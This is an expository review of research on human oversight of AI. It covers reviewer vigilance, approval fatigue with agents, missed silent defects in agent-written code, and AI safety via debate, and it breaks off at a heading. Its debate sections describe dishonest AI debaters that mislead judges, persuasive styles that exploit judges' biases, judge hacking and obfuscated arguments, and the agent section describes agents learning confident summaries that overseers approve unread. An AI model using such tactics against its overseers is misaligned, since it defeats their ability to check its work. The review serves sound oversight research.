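Signal detection theory separates two reasons for missing a fault. Suppose that every output strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious, and that faulty ones tend to look worse. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the faulty and sound outputs are on this scale. The criterion, c, is how suspicious an output must look before the reviewer raises an alarm. If the reviewer flags a share H of the faulty outputs and a share F of the sound ones, then

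d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A higher c means a stricter criterion for raising alarms, and so a more lenient attitude to the model.

A reviewer who catches 80% of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones has a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.5 and a response bias (c) of 0.4. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, the reviewer catches 8 and also flags about 50 sound ones, so only 14% of the alarms are real. If the developer improves the model until only one output in 1,000 is faulty, the same reviewer still raises about 51 alarms, and under 2% of them are real.

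Few people would go on raising about 60 false alarms for each fault they found, and in theory they shouldn't. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should flag an output when

P(evidence if faulty) / P(evidence if sound) > (sound outputs per faulty one) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The improved model raises the number of sound outputs per faulty one from 99 to 999, so the reviewer should demand about ten times as much evidence. The original criterion makes sense if a miss costs about 36 times as much as a false alarm. With the same costs and the same sensitivity, the best criterion for the improved model gives the last row of this table:

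| Faulty outputs per 1,000 | Faults caught | Sound outputs flagged | Alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 5% | 58 | 14% |
| 1, same criterion | 80% | 5% | 51 | 1.6% |
| 1, stricter criterion | 46% | 0.5% | 5 | 8% |

The reviewer is as skilled as before and has responded sensibly to a better model, but now misses more than half of the model's faults. Fewer faults get through in total, so this may be acceptable if they are all about equally harmful. If the remaining faults are the most harmful ones, it's a poor outcome, because each miss now does more harm and the reviewer should not have relaxed.

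People do seem to shift their criterion in this way. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search with rare targets to one where about half the trials had a target. Rarity made people much less willing to report a target (a Hedges' g of 1.80) but had no significant effect on sensitivity. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

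The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, they mostly learn that they were right to report nothing. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies may overstate the problem for jobs where feedback is scarce, which would include most rating work.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate describe experiments from 1963 that reached opposite conclusions, one finding that people adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a target and the other that they became less sensitive to it. A third possibility is that people stop looking for a while, which lowers both correct detections and false alarms and is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two. Recent work reviewed by Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* favours a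 stricter criterion combined with lapses of attention. Lapses also matter when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) found that people missed such targets mainly when their thoughts had drifted. The remedy depends on the cause, because a rest may help someone who has stopped looking but gives an attentive reviewer no new reason to expect a fault.

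### The irony of automation

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. When the routine part of a job is automated, the person has to supervise the machine and take over when it fails, but they lose the practice that would prepare them to do so, and they lose more of it as the machine improves.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files and running code. Agents often pause to ask permission, and users who approve one request after another may stop paying attention to the requests, which is known as approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents also erodes the knowledge and judgment needed to supervise them.

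Theirs is a position paper with no new data. Its evidence of approval fatigue comes largely from developers' accounts of their own experience, and it gives no approval rates. An approval rate alone would not show whether users are still paying attention, since a user who approves 95% of requests may have stopped reading or may have a reliable agent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approvals hold steady, or that do not rise as the agent's work becomes more complex.

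Most of the evidence on loss of skill concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay. They may lose more skill than people who check the AI's work. Practice at checking can improve that skill. The unaided fact-checkers studied by Jain and colleagues became more accurate over successive rounds, though this may be partly because the better ones were more likely to return. These fact-checkers had to work out each answer themselves, whereas someone can approve an agent's requests without doing so.

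Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired overseer approves a plan because its summary reads well, and the developer counts the approval as a success and trains on it. The agent then learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next overseer less careful. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever overseers approve plans they haven't checked carefully. Each step is plausible, but they don't report measuring the whole loop in a deployed system.

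### Silent defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) directly measured how people supervise agents. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, several of whom said they checked less after a run of good results. One noticed the lapse only when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect but still passed them. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

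Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Most had done some checking of their own:

| What participants did | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
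| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed another two without a targeted check. In one silent defect, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but someone who thought of refunds could enter a charge and an equal refund and check that the balance was zero. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

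Four of the six tasks began with faulty code, so this was not a test of vigilance. People missed most of the silent defects even though faults were common, and a reviewer who expects one fault in 1,000 has less reason to search for it.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and their success with silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. They checked no more often than before, but they chose better places to check. Practice could explain some of this gain.

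### Planting errors

If people miss faults because they seldom meet any, a developer can add some. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials, and students got no feedback on their answers. The researchers then mixed in 50 extra trials that always contained a T, and showed students where it was after they answered. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials without raising more false alarms.

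Planting targets helped people detect only similar targets. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and one of the letters made up 80% of the planted targets. Detection of that letter in ordinary trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while the other letter's rise from 66.9% to 69.9% was not significant. When the planted trials never included one of the letters, students got no better at detecting it. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, which may explain these results.

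Feedback on the planted trials was useful but not essential. This fits with Caruso and colleagues' finding that feedback on every trial makes performance worse. Constant feedback shows people how rare targets are, whereas planting targets makes them seem more common.

For the reviewer who faces one real fault in 1,000 outputs, adding 50 outputs with planted faults would raise the share of alarms that flag a real or planted fault from under 2% to about 45%, with 5% more to read. The developer could also measure how many of the planted faults the reviewer catches. But a developer can plant only the kinds of fault it knows about. A reviewer trained on invented citations may look for those and miss a flawed argument, and a model more capable than its overseers may fail in ways unlike any the developer knows about.

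Many countries already require airports to do something similar, using a system that projects images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners immediately when they have spotted one. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, but performance data are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how well it works now. Results outside airports are mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, though they also increased false alarms. Making people wait before answering did not work, and studies disagree about whether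 a second searcher helps.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors in agents' work and using missed ones to decide when a reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working to score well on it. A reviewer could learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

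### Breaks, shorter sessions and rotation

The evidence for breaks is older and more direct. Mackworth tested a half-hour rest, and Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection. These were simple watching tasks, and an interruption might do more harm to someone halfway through a long argument or a complicated program.

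Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks, shifts shared among several people, and rotation between doing the work with AI and doing it without. Rotation is meant to preserve skill as well as attention, but they report no trial of it with people overseeing agents. Rest also doesn't make faults more common, so a rested reviewer who expects a fault in one of every 1,000 cases still has reason to require strong evidence before raising an alarm.

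## Do human judges decide better when two AIs argue?

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers, so at least one of them is wrong every time. The judge therefore can't assume the next argument is sound, as a reviewer reasonably might after reading many sound outputs in a row. Debate should also make deference harder, because trusting the model doesn't help a judge choose when one copy of it argues for yes and another for no.

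Someone rating the answers of a model that is right 75% of the time needs strong evidence to reject one. When two copies of that model debate, each side is equally likely to be right at the start, so fairly weak evidence can decide the matter. However, the judge no longer learns which answer the model would have given by itself. If that answer is right 95% of the time, accepting it is better than relying on a judge who is right 88% of the time. Debate is therefore meant for cases where nobody can assume that the model's own answer is correct or honest.

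An opponent also gives the judge new evidence by showing which claims survive without a convincing rebuttal. Suppose an opponent convincingly rebuts 80% of false claims and 20% of true ones. A true claim is then four times as likely to survive as a false one, so survival quadruples the odds that a claim is true. If the opponent convincingly rebuts true claims as often as false ones, the judge learns nothing from a claim's survival.

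### When only the debaters can read the story

The first tests with people found no benefit from debate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used hired writers, who argued for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose an answer, with the story on the screen. Quotations picked by the writers made the workers more accurate, but adding the writers' arguments did not help further.

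*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments to an earlier experiment in which the arguments did not respond to each other. Judges now had up to five minutes for each decision. Under ordinary incentives, they were right 72% of the time with both rounds of argument and 75% with only the story and quotations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

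In both of those experiments, judges could consult the story. Michael and colleagues hid it from judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, so the debaters knew something the judges did not. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Debaters could show the judge short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a similar design with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. These two studies compared debate with consultancy, in which a single debater argued for the wrong answer half the time.

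| Who argued | Judges' accuracy, consultancy | Judges' accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 78% | 88% |

Consultancy seems to have looked safe with GPT-4 because the model was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 60% of the time when a person did. GPT-4 also debated poorly and kept repeating quotations. AI models are no longer this weak at arguing. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, mainly because it supplied more information faster. Each conversation had only one persuader, so the results bear more directly on consultancy than on debate.

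Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who answered 50% and left at once would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in consultancies with people. By this measure, questioning a lone human consultant was worse than not trying, because judges spent extra rounds and were sometimes confidently wrong.

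The debates that judges got wrong show where the method was weak. In 46% of them the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which a better debater might fix. In 38% the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Judges were swayed by rhetoric or style in 8%. (Some debates had several faults.)

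Khan and colleagues' judges were right 60% of the time with no help, so even consultancy improved their accuracy. The judges were also practised, with 21 kept from an original 30 after training and testing. Letting them question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy, although interruptions had seemed to help in Irving and Askell's informal trial. Their confidence was informative, since they were at least 75% sure in 65% of static debates and 94% of those judgements were right.

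All of this depended on genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them a dishonest debater could invent a different plot, and a judge who hadn't read the story could not tell.

### Judges who already hold an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges on Covid-19, a subject on which people already have opinions, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about Covid-19 and 34 sceptics. Each person judged several claims that scientific papers had supported or contradicted, before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which acted as either a consultant or a pair of debaters.

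Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it nearly unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Mainstream judges and sceptics started out almost equally accurate, since a person can hold broadly mainstream views without knowing whether a specific claim about masks is true. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% and raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%, so debate was clearly better only for the mainstream group.

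Judges in the consultancy sessions often deferred to the consultant. In 140 sessions, a consultant arguing for the wrong answer faced a judge who had started with the right one, and in 71 of them the judge switched to the wrong answer. Consultants arguing for the right answer were more persuasive, winning over 62 of the 83 judges who had started out wrong. But more judges had started out right than wrong, so consultants had more chances to mislead a judge than to correct one, and they misled slightly more judges than they corrected.

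Judges who started with the right answer were more likely to keep it when the AI had an opponent. Mainstream judges abandoned it in about 13% of debates and 36% of consultancies. Debate was not significantly better than consultancy at correcting judges who started out wrong, however confident they were at first.

Debate also made judges' stated probabilities more accurate. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies.

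### Five hundred people and unfamiliar science

In these experiments the debaters had a text or reference sources to draw on. But a more capable model may know more than its judge without having a document to quote. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate under this condition in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people recruited online who each judged one case. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and had no verified quotations to use.

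The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. Each participant first chose between two general statements, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that they don't. Roughly half chose correctly. Participants then chose between two specific statements that followed from those positions. For example, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it only funded research and gave up. One debater pointed to Concorde, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. After three short rounds of debate, participants chose again.

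Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone and answered the same question afterwards, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant gain. The 80 people who questioned a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The published percentages imply the following numbers of people:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Started right, switched to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Started wrong, switched to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
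| Right at the end | 53 of 92 | 39 of 80 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58%, 68% | 57%, 73% |

Consultancy changed more minds than debate and made people more confident, but it moved them toward wrong answers about as often as toward right ones. Debate corrected people at a similar rate while leaving most right answers unchanged, much as it had for mainstream judges in the Covid-19 study. An opponent seems to help mainly by keeping people from being persuaded to abandon right answers.

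That fits an exploratory analysis of single persuaders in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Persuaders arguing for the truth had a substantial advantage with people who were already 90% confident, but almost none with people who were 50% confident. Participants in Carro and colleagues' consultancies started out unsure, so a wrong consultant could persuade them about as easily as a right one.

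The debate group began below 50%, partly because the false statements were written to be plausible, and finished at 57.6%, a score that 92 people could easily have reached by guessing. The group had also started lower than the consultancy group, and the nine-point gap between their final scores is small enough to be chance. The evidence that debate helped is that people who switched answers corrected a mistake 19 times and made a new one only 4 times. Even so, people who had begun with the false general belief rose only from 20.0% to 44.4%.

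Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading one debate helped people answer a related question. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right on 50.6% of the first questions and 58.4% of the second. The paper describes this as transfer, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). The paper also notes that these people ended up about as accurate as those who answered the original question, but the margin of error, from 13 points worse to 15 points better, is too wide for that comparison to be useful.

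### Adding up several judges

The best result came from combining judges' votes. Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate, put them in 72 groups of three after the fact, and calculated how each group would have voted. Under majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the judge's stated confidence, so that one judge at 90 would outvote two at 40, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

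Both gains were significant, but the two rules differed by only two groups out of 72 at the end. The groups never met or voted, so the 65.3% comes from applying a rule to existing answers, and the rule still needs a test on new ones. Groups in which most members started with the false general belief reached 44.4%.

In a separate condition, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes, but the discussion did not make them more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before it and 62.2% after. People who said they were more confident were right more often. Across everyone who judged a debate alone or before a group discussion, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% among those who were at least 75% confident.

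### Weaker AI judges

A developer would rather not pay three people to read every debate. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges weaker than Claude Opus 4.5, and the results varied from model to model:

| Judge | Before the debate | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
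| Gemma 3 (4B) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the AI judges, only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most AI judges were still far more accurate than people after the debates. The facts were probably in their training data, so a debate could raise their accuracy less and lower it more.

To create misinformed judges, the researchers instructed some models to hold a false general belief. The results were again mixed, as debate made misinformed Claude Sonnet 4 judges slightly less accurate, from 13% to 8%, but raised the accuracy of misinformed Gemini 2.5 Pro judges from 4% to 20%. An instruction to believe something is an imperfect substitute for a real belief, since the model may take it as an order to keep defending that view.

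When a panel of three AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussed a debate, a judge who was the only one with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a judge who was the only one with the wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time. Requiring the judges to agree lowered the panels' accuracy from 49% to 44%. Panels that mixed different models and personas did better after discussion, at least when they had seven members.

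AI judges have benefited more from debate when facts are hidden from them. With the science-fiction stories, GPT-4 Turbo judges were right 48% of the time unaided, 54% with a consultant and 76% with a debate. Human judges did better in all three conditions. Debate beat consultancy partly because the AI judge accepted the consultant's answer too readily, about 90% of the time according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

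In the Covid-19 study, AI judges instead did better than people. After debates, GPT-4o judges given personas modelled on the participants reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves. But the debaters were also GPT-4o, so the AI judges were no weaker than the debaters.

Debate between strong models has helped less reliably when no information is hidden from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that debate did not consistently beat letting the AI judge answer directly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report that debate improves on consultancy in code, logic and mathematics, but only for judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell had a similar intuition about human judges. A threshold would explain Gemma's collapse, but not why Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing.

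### When one side argues in a persuasive style

The debaters in these studies tried to win, but nobody had told them to exploit a particular weakness in the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one debater exploits such a weakness. Each of 369 participants judged a debate about a short detective mystery with a known solution. One AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Participants had not read the mystery, and they earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

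In most of the debates, one side used a style aimed at a known bias. The four styles targeted anchoring, the failure to notice fallacies, respect for jargon and the preference for longer answers. For every mystery, the researchers gave each style to the honest side in some versions and the dishonest side in others, so they could separate the style's effect on judges from the effect of arguing for the truth.

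The styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them (with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2). The calculation was

shift = ½ × [P(choose A when A uses the style) − P(choose A when B uses it)]

so moving the style from one side to the other changed the vote by about 17 points. The estimates for single styles were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was significant alone, nor did they differ detectably from one another. The experiment therefore supports a general effect of persuasive style, but cannot say which styles matter. Liu and colleagues also used only versions that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so an ordinary debate might show a smaller effect.

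When asked afterwards, only 30% of participants correctly identified the side using a biased style. Those who did had chosen that side less often than other participants (48% compared with 63%). Noticing the style may have made them less likely to be swayed by it, but people may also find more fault with a side they have just voted against.

Speaking order appeared to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, there were only four mysteries, each with a fixed speaking order, so two of them may have been easier. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found an advantage for the second speaker instead. Carro and colleagues avoided order effects by having both debaters write at the same time.

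### How both results can hold

Carro and colleagues measured whether people were right more often after a debate than before it. Liu and colleagues measured whether changing one side's style changed the verdict. A judge can respond to both evidence and style, so debate could make people right more often even if style also affects their verdicts.

A rough model shows how they fit together. Let a be the judge's accuracy when neither side uses a persuasive style, and s the shift a style produces. If the honest side uses it in a share h of debates and the dishonest side in a share d, and the effects cancel when both do, then accuracy is

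a + s(h − d)

For illustration, suppose that a is 58% and s is 8.6 points, with one figure taken from each study. When both sides use the style equally often, accuracy stays at 58%, so the style's effect doesn't show up in the average. If only the honest side uses it, accuracy rises to about 67%. If only the dishonest side does, accuracy falls to about 49%, which is no better than chance but still above the 41% the judges started with.

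Average accuracy in an experiment therefore depends on how the debaters argue. Two copies of the same model, given the same instructions, will probably argue in similar styles, which keeps h and d close. A dishonest debater with little evidence has more reason to rely on style, and training that rewards winning could widen the difference between h and d.

Neither study took the measurements needed to settle how much protection an opponent gives. Liu and colleagues had no consultancy condition, and a persuasive style might shift verdicts by more than 8.6 points when no opponent answers it. They also did not ask participants for a verdict before the debate. Participants named the culprit only about half the time, but they might have done worse without a debate, because the innocent suspects were the ones that readers of the original mysteries had found most suspicious.

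## Can a debate be designed around predictable human error?

In the detective debates, a persuasive style swayed judges towards whichever side used it. This error is systematic because it pushes most judges in the same direction. Random errors differ from judge to judge and tend to cancel out when a panel votes, but adding judges does not correct systematic errors.

### What a larger panel can fix

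If five judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms cover three, four and five correct votes. They add up to 68% when p is 60% and 32% when p is 40%.

Some of the questions a real panel faces will probably mislead its judges. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other, misleading half. A single judge is then right on 60% of all questions, and a panel of five deciding by majority vote is right on about 63%. A panel of 101 would get nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong, for about 51% overall, which is worse than a single judge.

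The usual argument for larger panels is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its conditions, which include that voters are more likely to be right than wrong and that they decide independently. When their errors are correlated, each extra judge adds less. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small AI judges, gives the variance of a panel's average error as

e(1 − e)[1 + (K − 1)c] / K

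where K is the number of judges, e is each judge's error rate and c is the correlation between their errors. By this formula, K judges are worth K / [1 + (K − 1)c] independent ones, which never exceeds 1/c. At a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth two, the ratio in the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which measured panels of AI judges. A panel of any size would be worth at most 2.3. In *SLMJury*, the best panel of three AI judges was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 points more than the best single judge.

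People who read the same debate see the same misleading arguments. Majority votes still helped when Carro and colleagues combined people's answers, but a debater that learns a weakness most people share could win over the whole panel. This is judge hacking, and *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) calls for solutions to it. Liu and colleagues cite that paper on the benefits and vulnerabilities of juries.

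When designers know which mistake to expect, they can write a rule against it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the AI judge's instructions warn that a debater may cite mathematical results that don't exist, so the judge must reject any solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it. Under this rule the judge will reject some correct solutions, but a debater gains nothing by inventing a theorem.

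Liu and colleagues suggest giving human judges a checklist covering the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments. They report that such procedures have made court decisions more consistent, but consistent judges can all make the same mistake. Physical evidence may belong on the checklist, because participants in their study whose written explanations focused on it named the culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But better judges may have paid more attention to physical evidence, so an experiment would have to test whether pointing people towards it helps.

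### How little a judge needs to read

A debate can also give the judge less to decide. In a recursive debate, one AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. Its opponent, the challenger, disputes one of them, and the two repeat this with the disputed claim until a person can judge what remains. A debate about the hospital program might end with a single test on two patients who share a name and birth date.

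Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. The prover writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the challenger names one step that it says is wrong. The judge reads the step's number, its claimed result and its two inputs. For a computation with s steps, this takes at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits, or about 23 for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. The paper's own example is around 20 bits for an input of a million bits. No debate could manage with fewer if the answer depends on every bit of the input.

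These counts measure how much the judge reads, and most of the bits only tell the judge where to look. The verdict depends on the judge's check of a single step, which the challenger chooses. Suppose people misjudge one step in 10,000. A correct computation of a million steps would contain about 100 steps where a dishonest challenger could object and win. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the judge would check any step correctly. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest challenger can always find a real mistake if there is one.

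The paper calls this exchange cross-examination, a name OpenAI had already used for a different technique, questioning an earlier copy of a debater. The copy has no information about which point is now in dispute, so it cannot choose the meaning of an ambiguous statement to suit that point. In OpenAI's trials with people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could take the copy's place.

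Consistent answers also let a debater defend an argument too long for anyone to write out. Shah and colleagues note that cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can solve in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs can be exponentially long, though this again requires debaters with unlimited computing power. Cross-examination makes ambiguity harder to exploit but does not correct a judge who misunderstands a clear answer.

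### When nobody knows where people go wrong

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post for UK AISI, Irving (2025) proposed a way to limit the damage from unknown human errors. He treats a debate as a shortcut through a large tree of questions, in which people answer only the leaves, the questions at the ends of the branches. He assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones.

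The challenger may then replace the human answers to up to a fraction ε of all questions with anything it likes. If a claim depends on one human answer, the challenger can replace that answer and win. If the claim is that most of 99 studies support a drug, and people say that 66 of them do, the challenger has to change 17 answers to win. With unlimited debaters, the prover can win only if it has an argument that survives errors on any fraction ε of the questions.

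A list of every marked question would be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of the challenger and asking it whether it would reject each human answer that comes up. Resetting the copy after every question stops it from adapting to the debate, and testing it on a random sample of questions shows whether it rejects too many answers. However, the copy would need to have planned its rejections in advance, which Irving acknowledges could be very hard.

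It is also unclear which questions ε should be measured on. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer towards an unusual kind that makes up 0.5% of those questions. People could then be wrong on every question in the debate and still satisfy the assumption. Developers could avoid this by measuring errors on the questions that debates produce, but they would need to know the right answers.

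In a comment on the post, Wei Dai raised the opposite worry. Any one topic is a tiny share of all possible questions, so a challenger that knows the topic could reject every relevant answer, and even an honest prover would lose. Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when the right answers are unknown. Irving suggested comparing ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams that had more time. Another option was to raise ε until debate stopped being useful and then lower it a little. This would base the safety margin on how much useful work debate could still do rather than on how often people are wrong, and Irving conceded that the approach "isn't amazing".

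### Flaws that neither side can find

UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the requirements for debate to work. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that both debaters know exists but neither can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to work by Barnes in 2020, when it arose during experiments on debate.

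Their example is a large number made by multiplying two primes. A dishonest prover claims that the number is prime. It might divide the range up to the number's square root into ten intervals and claim that none of them contains a factor. A fast test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so they know that one of the ten claims is false. But the test does not reveal the factor, which is so hard to find that a widely used form of encryption depends on the difficulty. The challenger therefore has to guess which claim is false. If the prover divides the chosen interval into ten again, and then once more, the chance of guessing right every time is one in 1,000.

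A judge cannot easily tell a dishonest argument whose flaw neither debater can locate from an honest argument that is long and complicated. In both cases, one debater says the argument is sound, the other says it contains a mistake somewhere, and the steps the judge samples are nearly always correct. Cross-examining an earlier copy of the prover doesn't help, since that copy doesn't know where the flaw is either.

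One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this form can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own calculation is short. Recursive debate is attractive because the debaters have to spell out only a small part of the argument.

### Letting the opponent be unsure

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the opponent, now called the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. In the last round, a person judges the remaining subclaim, and the prover scores

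s × (a − p)

Here p is the estimator's probability, and a is 1 if the person says the subclaim is true and 0 if not. The prover sets s to +1 to mark p as too low and −1 to mark it as too high. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and calls 90% too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. The prover can gain on average only if it has information the estimator lacks, so hiding a flaw from both of them no longer helps it.

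Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator can defeat it on average without using vastly more computing power. They also prove that an honest prover can defeat any estimator, but only if it can answer all its subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong.

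If two-thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, and a 1% chance of error in each could mean a 10% chance that the conclusion fails. The protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable, even true ones. It is therefore a poor fit for long mathematical proofs, where every step has to hold, though software can check some of them. It works better for legal and scientific claims that rest on many independent pieces of evidence.

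The first guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a dishonest prover might still win on some of them. The computation the estimator needs also grows quickly with the number of subclaims, q. The proof's bound includes the factor 2^(3q), which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. By that bound, splitting a claim into 99 studies at once would be infeasible. The theory is also recent, and the first version's definition of stability made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this.

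### Checking at random

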